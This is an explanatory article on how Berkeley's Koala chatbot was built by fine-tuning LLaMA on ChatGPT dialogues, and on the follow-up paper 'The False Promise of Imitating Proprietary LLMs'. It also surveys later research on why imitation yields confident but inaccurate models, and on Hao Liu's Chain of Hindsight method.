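# Hao Liu, the Koala chatbot and "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs"

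## April 2023: how Koala was built, and Hao Liu's part in it

Koala is a chatbot that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in April 2023 for academic use. They made it by training LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on dialogue from the web, especially conversations that users had with OpenAI's ChatGPT and posted online. Hao Liu, then a student in the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research Lab, was one of the seven people on the team.

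The following month all seven, with Charlie Snell as an eighth author, published a paper on whether the method they had just used to build a chatbot works. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) named Koala among the projects whose optimistic claims they wanted to check. They concluded that chatbots made this way pick up ChatGPT's manner but little of its knowledge.

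### Base models, fine-tuning and distillation

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Developers first train it to do this on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. In *Lecture 8* of a Berkeley course, Liu (2024) gave the scale of Meta's Llama models as 1.5 trillion tokens of training text and 7 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A base model has learned a great deal from its training text, but it only continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because many web pages consist of lists of questions.

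Developers turn an existing language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on a smaller, chosen set of queries paired with good replies. The companies behind the leading chatbots had paid for large amounts of human annotation to get such replies. It is cheaper to take them from an existing chatbot. This is a form of distillation, in which the model that supplies the replies is called the teacher and the model that trains on them is called the student.

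In classic distillation, the trainer knows how the teacher model works and can often use the full probability distribution it assigns to each next token. An outsider using ChatGPT gets only the text it produces. Gudibande and colleagues call this restricted case "model imitation", where the teacher is proprietary and its training data, architecture and probabilities are hidden.

In early 2023 a student model suddenly became easy to get. ChatGPT was available only as a service, but Meta had made LLaMA available to researchers, and a leaked copy of its weights (the trained parameters) circulated widely, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Koala* entry. By mid-March hobbyists had LLaMA's smallest version running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, at ten seconds per token, according to software developer Simon Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device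 large language model development*.

On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) published *Alpaca*, which describes how they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 demonstrations generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They reported that the resulting model behaved much like text-davinci-003 in a preliminary evaluation of single exchanges, and that anyone could reproduce the model for under $600.

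Koala followed about three weeks later. Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) presented it as evidence on whether a handful of companies would control the most capable models, or whether smaller open models could come close to them if their makers chose the training data well.

### The training data

The Berkeley team started from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, a larger base model than Stanford's, and assembled seven sources of data. They trained one version, Koala-Distill, on only the two sources they classed as ChatGPT distillation data, and another, Koala-All, on all seven.

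| Source | Contents | Approximate size | In Koala-Distill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Conversations with ChatGPT that users posted online | 30,000 after filtering | Yes |
| HC3 | Questions with answers from people and from ChatGPT | 60,000 human and 27,000 ChatGPT answers | Yes |
| Open Instruction Generalist (three parts) | School maths, poems turned into songs, plots and dialogue | 30,000 | No |
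| Alpaca | Instructions with replies from text-davinci-003 | 52,000 | No |
| Anthropic HH | Pairs of chatbot replies, with the one people preferred | 160,000 | No |
| WebGPT | Questions with two answers and human scores | 20,000 | No |
| OpenAI summarization | Human judgements between two summaries | 93,000 | No |

The ShareGPT collection began with around 60,000 dialogues, and the team cut it to around 30,000 by removing repeated queries and non-English conversations. It was the only one of the main instruction sources with multi-turn conversations. HC3, Alpaca and the Open Instruction Generalist data consist of single questions with single answers.

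The team's label for the first two sources is a little imprecise. HC3 contains more than twice as many human answers as ChatGPT answers, and the team used both, so Koala-Distill did not learn from ChatGPT alone. The "open-source" group also includes Alpaca's data, which an OpenAI model generated. Comparing the two versions of Koala therefore does not cleanly isolate the effect of imitating a proprietary model.

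Training took six hours for two epochs (two passes through the data) on a single server with eight Nvidia A100 chips. Geng and colleagues estimated that the same run would typically cost under $100 on cheaper rented machines that the provider can reclaim at any time. That estimate covers only the computing for fine-tuning. Meta had already paid for the base model, and users had already posted the replies they got from ChatGPT.

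### Preference markers

Three of the sources contain bad answers alongside good ones, and the Koala team kept both. Because fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the answers it is trained on, the team put a short phrase, called a preference marker, in front of each response to indicate how people had rated it.

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and raters have compared two replies. One explains that air scatters blue light more than red, and the other claims that the sky reflects the sea. The training data puts the words "a helpful answer" before the first reply and "an unhelpful answer" before the second. The model learns to give the false reply only after "an unhelpful answer", and the developers always supply the positive marker, "a helpful answer", when they evaluate it. Ordinary fine-tuning raises p(y | x), the probability of reply y given query x, while training with markers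 raises p(y | x, m), where m is the marker.

The bad answer is therefore usable data, because the model can learn from the contrast between it and the good answer. Geng and colleagues credited the idea to three earlier lines of work, including Liu's.

The Koala team gave the positive marker to all data without human ratings, including all of the ChatGPT data. A fluent ChatGPT reply with a factual error would therefore have gone into training as a helpful answer. The markers also could not help Koala-Distill, because all of its examples had the positive marker.

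### The user study

The team tested Koala on two sets of 180 prompts. The first was the Stanford group's test set for Alpaca, which resembles Alpaca's training data. The Berkeley researchers compiled the second from real queries that people had posted online, most of them conversational. They removed queries that overlapped too closely with a training example (a score above 20% on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences). They also removed coding and non-English prompts because their raters could not reliably judge the replies.

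About 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated the models' replies. Each saw a prompt with two replies, without knowing which model had written each one, and chose the better reply or called a tie. They were told to consider both quality and correctness.

Raters judged Koala-All and Alpaca about equal on Alpaca's prompts. On the Berkeley prompts, they preferred Koala-All in nearly half the cases and rated it at least as good as Alpaca in 70%. Koala matched or beat ChatGPT in more than half the cases. This last result was the most striking, given how little Koala cost to fine-tune, but it counts ties in Koala's favour, so ChatGPT could still have won outright in a large minority of comparisons.

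The choice of prompts matters too. Geng and colleagues conceded that the conversational set looked more like Koala's training data than Alpaca's, but argued that it also looked more like what people would use an assistant for. That seems fair for the comparison with Alpaca. A harder problem is that crowd workers who don't know a subject can judge an answer by little except how it reads. Leaving out coding prompts was sensible given who the raters were, but it also removed a kind of question on which wrong answers are unusually easy to expose, since code either runs or fails.

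Koala's makers had expected the extra data to help at least somewhat, and had already made Koala-All their main model on that assumption. To their surprise, raters slightly preferred Koala-Distill on both test sets. By the counts in the table, Koala-All was trained on roughly 355,000 further examples on top of about 117,000 (the team itself spoke of "twice as much" additional data), and the extra examples apparently did not improve it.

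Geng and colleagues warned that the difference might not be significant. If each of 180 prompts yields one verdict, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points from the choice of prompts alone. So the study doesn't show that the open data did harm, but it is evidence against any large benefit that these raters could see. The team suggested that one might fine-tune a good assistant entirely on the outputs of larger models, if the prompts resembled those of real users.

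### A hope and a warning

The team concluded from these results that carefully chosen data might let a small model capture much of the performance of a large one, and perhaps even match it one day. They suggested that the research community might therefore get safer, more factual and more capable models by working on datasets than by simply building bigger systems.

But in their section on limitations, Geng and colleagues reported that Koala invented facts and stated them with great confidence, which they thought was probably a result of the dialogue fine-tuning. They offered a conjecture for future work, that a small model might pick up the "confident style" of a bigger one sooner than it picks up the accuracy.

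If the conjecture is right, though, it weakens the evidence for the hope. A hurried rater is likely to overrate a model that has learned its teacher's tone but not its accuracy, and the case for Koala's parity with ChatGPT rested on such raters. The April study couldn't distinguish between the two possibilities because it included no test with known right answers. The team added such tests in May.

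The team also listed limits common to chatbots of the time, including social biases from the training data, lapses of common sense and trouble with sarcasm. They had included adversarial prompts from ShareGPT and the Anthropic data to make Koala harder to misuse, and they ran OpenAI's moderation filter over the public demo. They described Koala as a research prototype and told people not to use it outside research.

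According to Koala's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the download contains only the numerical difference between Koala's weights and LLaMA's, so a user needs LLaMA to reconstruct the chatbot. The licence permits only academic research, and makes use subject to Meta's licence, OpenAI's terms for the data and ShareGPT's privacy practices. No formal paper on Koala followed. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the team described its datasets but did not make all of them available.

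### Liu's documented role

Geng and colleagues listed the project's four students alphabetically (Xinyang Geng, Arnav Gudibande, Hao Liu and Eric Wallace), so the order doesn't show who contributed most. Pieter Abbeel, Sergey Levine and Dawn Song were the advisors. Some of the engineering can be traced to Geng. The suggested citation for EasyLM, the software the team used to train Koala, names only him, as a copy on GitHub's *Gemma EasyLM* page shows. Hugging Face's *Commit History* (2023) shows that the account "young-geng" uploaded the weights on 6 April.

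Liu's part in Koala is clearest in the preference markers, for which the team cited his paper with Sferrazza and Abbeel, *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023). Its method places good and bad answers together in one training sequence, and it uses human ratings from the same three sources as Koala. Liu is fifth of eight authors on the May paper, where a note marks Gudibande, Wallace and Snell as equal contributors. His other papers from 2023 and 2024, as listed on dblp's *Hao Liu 0055* page, are mostly about different problems, especially how to let models handle very long inputs.

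Liu comes closest to giving a view on imitation in the Chain of Hindsight paper, which he wrote with two co-authors. They judged the ShareGPT conversations better and more diverse than the open human-preference datasets because models weaker than ChatGPT had written the responses in those datasets. Yet in their comparison, human raters rated a model trained on the open data with Chain of Hindsight equal to Koala, and preferred a combination of the two to Koala alone. This suggests that the training method limited what Koala-All gained from its extra data, though this evidence, too, comes from human raters comparing replies.

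No statement of who did what on Koala has been found, nor any comment by Liu alone on imitation or confirmation of his current position. dblp lists only a Berkeley affiliation for him.

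## May 2023 to 2024: the experiment that tested imitation

For the May paper, Gudibande and colleagues combined crowd ratings like Koala's with tests that had known right answers. They also separately varied how much ChatGPT output a model trained on and how capable the model was to begin with. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) revised the paper for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, retitled it *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, and added tests of mathematics and summarization.

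### How the experiment worked

The team first built a training set for broad imitation, which means trying to copy everything a teacher model does. The set contained about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3 and 10,000 exchanges from two Discord servers where people could talk to ChatGPT bots. The team left out HC3's human answers, which Koala-Distill had included, so the experiment was a cleaner test of imitation. The queries were also varied. On average, a query and its nearest neighbour in the set had a BLEU similarity of 8%, compared with 61% in an established instruction dataset.

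For local imitation, the attempt to copy a teacher on a single task, the researchers used questions like those in Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual queries with answers in Wikipedia. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from the benchmark, showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar pairs until they had 6,000. For the 2024 version, they also collected ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages from a Reddit dataset.

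They fine-tuned three base models: OpenAI's older GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. The amount of broad imitation data ran from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. They judged the results by:

- **Crowd raters.** On Mechanical Turk, 71 people compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided.
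- **GPT-4.** OpenAI's newer model compared replies to the same prompts.
- **Benchmarks.** MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Natural Questions tests recall of facts, and HumanEval asks for short Python programs and runs them. The 2024 version adds GSM8K, a set of school maths problems in words.

### More data or a bigger model

Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's replies equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The authors were surprised at first by how good the replies looked. GPT-4 rated them lower, with no more than about half judged equal or better on the paper's charts, but its ratings rose and levelled off in the same places as the human ratings. On the benchmarks, the imitation models looked no better than the LLaMA models they started from, and sometimes worse.

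When the team trained the 13-billion-parameter model on more ChatGPT output, its human ratings soon stopped rising, and its benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. Using a larger base model with the same amount of imitation data raised both the ratings and the scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the gap between open models and ChatGPT came mostly from the base model and had little to do with fine-tuning data.

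"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" argued that this result was predictable, given how little imitation data was used. According to Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023), the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on a trillion tokens. The largest imitation set was roughly 6,700 times smaller. The authors thought that broadly matching ChatGPT from such a base would take imitation data closer to the scale of the original training data, and they did not know whether that was feasible.

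The evidence on data is better than the evidence on base models. The team used model size as a proxy for base model quality, as they acknowledged in a footnote, and tested only three sizes. The smallest model, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, came from a different company and an earlier generation than LLaMA, so any difference between it and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA may not be due to size alone.

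### Confident and wrong

To understand why raters liked models that had learned so little, the team compared the models' replies with ChatGPT's on several measures of style. They also asked ChatGPT the same question twice and compared its two replies, as a rough ceiling for similarity.

| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
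| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Uses a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's reply | -0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By the end, the imitation model used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT. It learned tone fastest, matching ChatGPT's level with 20 million tokens. This fits the Koala team's conjecture about confident style.

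The paper gives one example in full, a question about how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE. Both train a system by reward. REINFORCE adjusts the system's behaviour according to the rewards it happened to receive, which makes learning noisy. Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by adding a second component, the critic, which estimates how good a situation is. ChatGPT explained this mostly correctly. The imitation model's reply had the same structure, with an opening overview, a numbered list and a closing summary, but it was wrong throughout. For instance, it claimed that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. Standard REINFORCE has no critic, but a rater new to the subject could easily miss the error.

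### What a preference rating measures

One example doesn't establish that raters generally missed errors, and the paper reports no fact-check of the replies they saw. The raters' prompts and the benchmarks also covered different tasks. The 255 prompts, for example, excluded code, which is all that HumanEval tests. So the raters may have been partly right, and the imitation model may have done about as well as ChatGPT on many everyday requests.

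A controlled experiment later that year makes the explanation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* more credible. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write either assertively or hesitantly. Crowd workers marked the errors in each text, and the researchers checked a subset themselves for comparison. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive. Perceived assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), although good answers may tend to sound more assured.

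Replacing the crowd with a language model doesn't remove the problem. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), GPT-4 rated answers with several minor factual errors above answers that were correct but short (Elo ratings of 1,206 and 1,096). Expert annotators showed the weakest bias towards length, which supports Gudibande and colleagues' recommendation to use judges who know the subject and prompts hard enough to expose a difference. Human judges also called more ties than the language models did, which may partly explain why the crowd's 70%, which includes ties, was so much higher than GPT-4's figure.

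Presentation was still associated with winning votes in 2026. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from a French government site where people compare two anonymous chatbots. Responses with more bold type had higher odds of winning, even after they accounted for length and language. When they corrected the ranking for presentation, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, but comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no sign that the new ranking measured capability better. Length and formatting can accompany real quality, so correcting for them may also remove some real differences in quality.

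Human preferences still have some value. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports that the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, yet across ten models the human ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with overall benchmark progress. The ratings had no clear relation to competition mathematics, though ten models are too few to say much about that. Developers can use ratings to learn whether people like using a model, but they need a test with known answers to find out whether the model is right.

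### Copying one task and copying everything

Imitation sometimes raised scores, even though the broad models failed on the benchmarks. The 2024 paper compares the two kinds of imitation on factual questions and on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The summary score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
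|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | Broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | Local | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | Broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | Local | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | (teacher) | 31 | 39.9 |

On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter model initially scored 20, 11 points below ChatGPT's 31. Local imitation raised its score to 27, but broad imitation lowered it from 20 to 15, below the score of the 7-billion-parameter model without imitation training.

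Gudibande and colleagues took this as evidence that one can feasibly distil a specific behaviour from ChatGPT. But it is doubtful that the 6,000 examples taught the model many facts. According to *LLaMA*, the untouched 13-billion-parameter model scored 20.1 on Natural Questions with no examples in its prompt and 28.1 with five. For the 7-billion-parameter model the figures were 16.8 and 22.0. So five examples did about as much as local imitation did, and five examples can hardly contain the answers to the rest of the benchmark. What they can do is show the model what an answer should look like. The simplest reading is that local imitation did the same. (The 2024 paper is inconsistent about its own procedure here: the description of the setup mentions three examples in the prompt, while the caption to the scores calls them "zero-shot", meaning none.)

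This benchmark requires an exact match, so "Frank Sinatra" counts as correct but a friendly sentence explaining that he sang the song doesn't. A model trained on conversations will lean towards the friendly sentence. "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" attributes the losses to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The drop from 20 to 15 is therefore weak evidence that the model lost any knowledge. MMLU is a better test of that because the team scored it by checking which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, which a conversational style affects much less.

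Another problem is that the ten seed questions for the local training data came from the validation set of Natural Questions, which researchers hold back for checking their models. One of the ten also appears in the prompt the team used for scoring. Ten questions are too few to explain a seven-point gain unless the test was very small, but because of them the training examples had the same form as the test questions.

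Broad imitation improved summarization, closing 3.4 of the 12.6 points between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT, while local imitation closed 6.3. For the smaller model, broad and local imitation scored almost the same, at 28.7 and 29.2. The 2024 paper keeps the preprint's claim that broad imitation models do not improve "across every benchmark that we measured", which its own summarization scores contradict. The gain may be shallow, since on a stricter version of the score that counts shared pairs of words, broad imitation raised the larger model only from 11.6 to 11.9, compared with 17.0 for ChatGPT.

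### Other teams found gains

Other researchers using similar data posed the more serious challenge to the paper's wording. In June 2023, Wang, Ivison and colleagues reported in *How Far Can Camels Go?* that fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on ShareGPT conversations raised its score on MMLU from 42.3 to 49.3, on school maths from 14.5 to 27.0, and on coding from 28.6 to 34.1. ChatGPT scored 67.9, 76.0 and 88.4 on the same tests, so imitation closed about 27%, 20% and 9% of the gaps. The model's score on answering questions about passages in various languages fell from 43.2 to 30.5.

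*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), whose acknowledgements thank Liu, Geng and Wallace for discussions, has results for Vicuna, another chatbot made from LLaMA and ShareGPT data. They make an interesting contrast with the Berkeley results:

| Model | Imitation data | MMLU | GPT-4's rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B | 4.8M tokens | 37.3 | 5.95 |
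| Vicuna-7B | 370M tokens | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | None | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | (not applicable) | 70.0 | 7.94 |

Both teams found that a model learns the preferred style from a small amount of data and that ratings then level off, but they disagree about the effect of adding more. Vicuna's MMLU score kept rising as its makers added data, until the 7-billion-parameter model matched a base model nearly twice its size. That is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley paper's finding that more imitation data barely helps while a larger base model helps a lot. Neither team ran the comparison that would settle the disagreement, but Vicuna's larger quantity of data can't be the whole explanation, because a version trained on 184 million tokens, not far above Berkeley's maximum, had already reached 44.1 on MMLU.

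Wang and colleagues responded directly to the Berkeley paper. They agreed that existing data did not bring open models close to the best proprietary ones, but argued that imitation data covering a wide enough range of skills could significantly improve open models.

Those improvements may not consist of knowledge passing from teacher to student. In the same set of experiments, LLaMA-13B scored slightly higher on MMLU (50.6) after training on Flan V2, a collection of older language datasets and instructions written by people, with no ChatGPT replies. If data without the teacher's replies raises the score just as far, much of the gain probably comes from the student making better use of knowledge it already had. Gudibande and colleagues similarly described fine-tuning as a lightweight way to get a model to extract its own knowledge. These results fit that account better than their statement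 that imitation closes "little to none" of the gap.

### What the experiment left open

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" lists several weaknesses in its experiment. One is that ChatGPT's training data was unknown and might have included the benchmark questions. That would inflate ChatGPT's scores and make its lead over the imitation models look larger than it was, but it wouldn't explain why the imitation models' own scores failed to rise.

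Their choice of method is a bigger limitation. They trained the students only to reproduce finished replies, which they collected in simple ways. A developer could also use the teacher to grade the student's own attempts, or pick the questions the student most needs help with. Richer data could matter too. Within weeks, Mukherjee and Mitra (2023) reported in *Orca* that a 13-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4's step-by-step explanations more than doubled Vicuna-13B's score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The Berkeley experiment tested the kind of copying that hobbyists and academics were doing in the spring of 2023, so it can't rule out that a better method would achieve more.

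### From the preprint to the conference paper

Gudibande and colleagues concluded in the 2023 abstract that "model imitation is a false promise". In the 2024 abstract, they wrote that imitation can be useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs, but that it falls short of its full promise "in many ways". They had already reported both benefits in the body of the 2023 preprint, but not in its abstract. The 2024 version kept the title, with "LLMs" spelled out.

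One revision instead strengthened a claim. The preprint's abstract said that an "unwieldy amount" of imitation data might bridge the gap to ChatGPT, while the 2024 abstract reports that more imitation data alone cannot. The experiment stopped at 150 million tokens, which supports the earlier wording better, and the body of the 2024 paper still says that an extremely large and diverse dataset might be enough.

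The added tests gave mixed support to the paper's argument. Broad imitation produced little or no improvement on GSM8K, as on the original benchmarks, but the summaries were the one clear exception. Gudibande and colleagues didn't explain the new wording in either version. One of the conference's listings, which marks the paper as a spotlight poster, still has the old abstract, so the change probably came late.

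## Can a model be made safe by copying a safe one?

One of the two benefits that Gudibande and colleagues credited to imitation, avoiding toxic outputs, bears on safety. If a student model picks up its teacher's good behaviour as easily as it picks up numbered lists, a developer with little money could make a safe model by copying one that a richer company had already made safe.

### Copied refusals

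Gudibande and colleagues tested their models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings from the web, some of which invite an abusive continuation. They scored the models' continuations with Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier. The more ChatGPT output the 13-billion-parameter imitation model had trained on, the less toxic its text became. Their explanation was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to turn down questionable requests, and the imitation model learned to abstain in much the same way.

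"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes imitation models as inheriting the teacher's "safety and toxicity style". "Style" seems the right word, because Perspective scores the wording of a text. It gives refusals good scores, and would probably give equally good scores to polite instructions for poisoning a reservoir.

It's also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from copied refusals, because the team compared the student only with LLaMA and ChatGPT. A base model tends to continue offensive text with more offensive text. Training it to be any sort of polite assistant would probably raise its score, even if people had written all the training replies and none of them was a refusal.

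A perfect copy of a safe model would be as safe as the original, but real copies are imperfect, and they are likely to be worst where training examples are scarce. The ShareGPT examples cover only the improper requests that users tried and posted with ChatGPT's replies. The toxicity test doesn't measure how the imitation model would respond to a dangerous request that none of them tried, or to a disguised version of a familiar one.

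### Why copying can teach a model to guess

In the same paper, Gudibande and colleagues argued against alignment by imitation. They suggested that developers may want to avoid introducing new knowledge during fine-tuning, which would mean "do not imitate better models". Otherwise, they wrote, the developer trains the model to guess.

The argument is older than ChatGPT. Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, considered models that learn by reproducing what human experts do. An expert often acts on some fact that the model doesn't have. To match the expert's behaviour anyway, the model has to fill the gap from its own expectations. In symbols,

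P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h),

where x is the expert's action and h is the hidden fact. Producing x with the right frequency is equivalent to drawing a value of h at random from the model's prior and then acting as though the model had observed it. The model therefore guesses, and sounds as sure as the expert did. Gao thought this really bad for safety, partly because it fails silently: nothing in the output marks the guess as a guess.

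John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the idea to chatbots in a 2023 talk. According to the technology news site The Decoder, he imagined a fine-tuning example in which the model has to name the spin-off film about Han Solo. The example trains the model to recall a fact if the base model's training text included the answer, *Solo*, but otherwise the same correct answer trains it to make up a title. Schulman predicted that imitation models like Alpaca would hallucinate more for this reason, since a small model holds fewer facts than the model it copies.

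An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose there are 100 facts, of which the teacher knows 90 and the student 60, all of them among the teacher's 90. The teacher answers 90 questions and says "I don't know" to 10. For the 40 questions that the student can't answer, its training data therefore contain 30 confident answers and 10 admissions of ignorance. If the student can't tell these two groups apart, the best it can do on new questions that it can't answer is to copy the proportions and give a confident answer three times in four. Suppose also that one guess in ten is right. On a fresh 100 questions of the same kind:

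| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Student that copies the teacher | 63 | 27 | 10 |
| Student that answers only what it knows | 60 | 0 | 40 |

The copying student answers as often as its teacher, but 30% of its confident answers are false. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would still rank it above the honest student, with 63 correct answers to 60. The Berkeley team scored Natural Questions and MMLU this way, so their benchmark results can't show whether imitation made the students guess more.

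Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, pointed out that copying can also cause the opposite error. When the student model can answer a question that the teacher can't, copying trains the student to withhold a good answer.

A reader objected under Goldberg's post that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, models fine-tuned on demonstrations hallucinated less than both the base models and models further trained by reinforcement learning (in which a model is scored on answers it produces). Another reader replied that the advantage over reinforcement learning held only for the largest model. The comparison with the base models still stands, so fine-tuning on demonstrations can reduce some kinds of hallucination even if it encourages others. Neither side had a direct test in 2023.

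### What the tests found

The closest test came from a group that included two authors of the imitation paper, Eric Wallace and Sergey Levine. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on trivia questions. They first measured how unfamiliar each question was, by sampling 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. Then they trained three versions:

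- The first learned the correct answer to every question.
- The second learned the correct answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones.
- The third saw "I don't know" equally often, but without any link to familiarity.

As new questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second replied more often that it didn't know. The third model's behaviour did not vary with familiarity. Kang and colleagues concluded that a model responds to an unfamiliar question with the kind of response that was paired with unfamiliar questions in its training data.

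Gao and Schulman predicted this. All the answers in the first model's training data were true, so checking a teacher's replies for accuracy would not have prevented the guessing. The replies have to fit what the student knows, which is a problem for imitation because the teacher bases them on its own knowledge.

The length of training matters as well. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, worked with a base version of Google's PaLM 2. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never produced it under ten different prompts, with repeated sampling, and then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm.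 When they carried on to 50 passes, the harm was large. A simple formula described the relationship well:

test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. In the most extreme case, a model that trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at the best stopping point on questions that the base model had reliably answered. By the end it scored 55.8%.

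Koala was trained on two passes through its data, and the models in "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" were trained on one. If the result carries over, these models probably didn't train long enough to suffer much of this damage. But a long ChatGPT conversation is very different from a one-line fact, so the number of passes is only a rough guide.

Gekhman and colleagues mainly measured the loss of facts that the model already had, which may have a different cause from guessing about facts it never had. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for the cause of the loss by teaching models invented facts about places. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the invented places had realistic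 names, but by at most 4 when they had codes. If the damage came simply from learning to answer without knowledge, as in Schulman's account, the names should have made no difference. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

That counts against Schulman's account as an explanation of forgetting. It doesn't contradict the result of Kang and colleagues, because Kaplan's group defined a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model had previously got right. Both effects can be real, and a student model that copies a better-informed teacher is at risk of both.

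Kaplan and colleagues also ran what amounts to a small imitation experiment, training a student model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, whose replies an OpenAI model had written. After ordinary fine-tuning, a judge model chose the student's replies 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8%, but the student's accuracy on a set of held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. The researchers avoided this loss by adding a penalty for drifting away from an earlier snapshot of the same model. With the penalty, the student scored 52.3% with the judge and 85.2% on the facts.

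A more capable teacher doesn't remove the problem and can introduce new ones. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that student models had answered correctly before distillation and got wrong afterwards. On factual questions, the students had often picked up overconfidence that the teacher had acquired in reinforcement learning. On reasoning problems, some students had copied the teacher's habit of double-checking without the skill to do it well. They reached the right answer, checked it, and then switched to a wrong one, while teachers that continued from the same partial solutions stayed correct 89–95% of the time.

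### Liu's alternative: learning from feedback

If copying good answers is the problem, one response is to train the model on bad answers too, and label which are good and which are bad. Liu's Chain of Hindsight does this with ordinary fine-tuning. He and his co-authors proposed it as a simpler way to learn from human preferences than reinforcement learning, not specifically as a cure for hallucination.

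A training sequence contains a question, then the word "Bad" and a poor reply, then the word "Good" and a better reply. Other sequences reverse the order or use fuller phrases. The model learns to predict the sequence one token at a time, but the developers mask the feedback phrases out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −Σᵢ mᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where mᵢ is 1 if token xᵢ belongs to a reply and 0 if it belongs to the feedback. The model therefore reads the feedback without learning to write it. By the time it reaches the second reply, it has the first reply and the verdict on it in view, so what it learns is a comparison. In use, it gets only the positive phrase.

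Pairs of replies are often nearly identical, so the model may learn to repeat the first one. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues randomly hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training. They also mixed in some text of the kind used in the model's original training to preserve its general abilities.

They compared Chain of Hindsight with several other methods, including conditional fine-tuning, which puts a single marker before each reply, as in Koala-All's training. Human raters judged the replies in dialogues from Anthropic's preference data. For harmlessness, they preferred Chain of Hindsight in 42.4% of cases and conditional fine-tuning in 22.4%, with the rest tied. For helpfulness, the figures were 31.3% and 21.8%. On summaries, however, the smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with ordinary fine-tuning.

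Liu and colleagues compared Chain of Hindsight with Koala on questions from a held-out part of ShareGPT, which if anything favoured Koala. Chain of Hindsight matched Koala when trained on the open preference data alone, and beat it when the training data also included ShareGPT conversations. Single markers and ordinary fine-tuning on the open data both did much worse.

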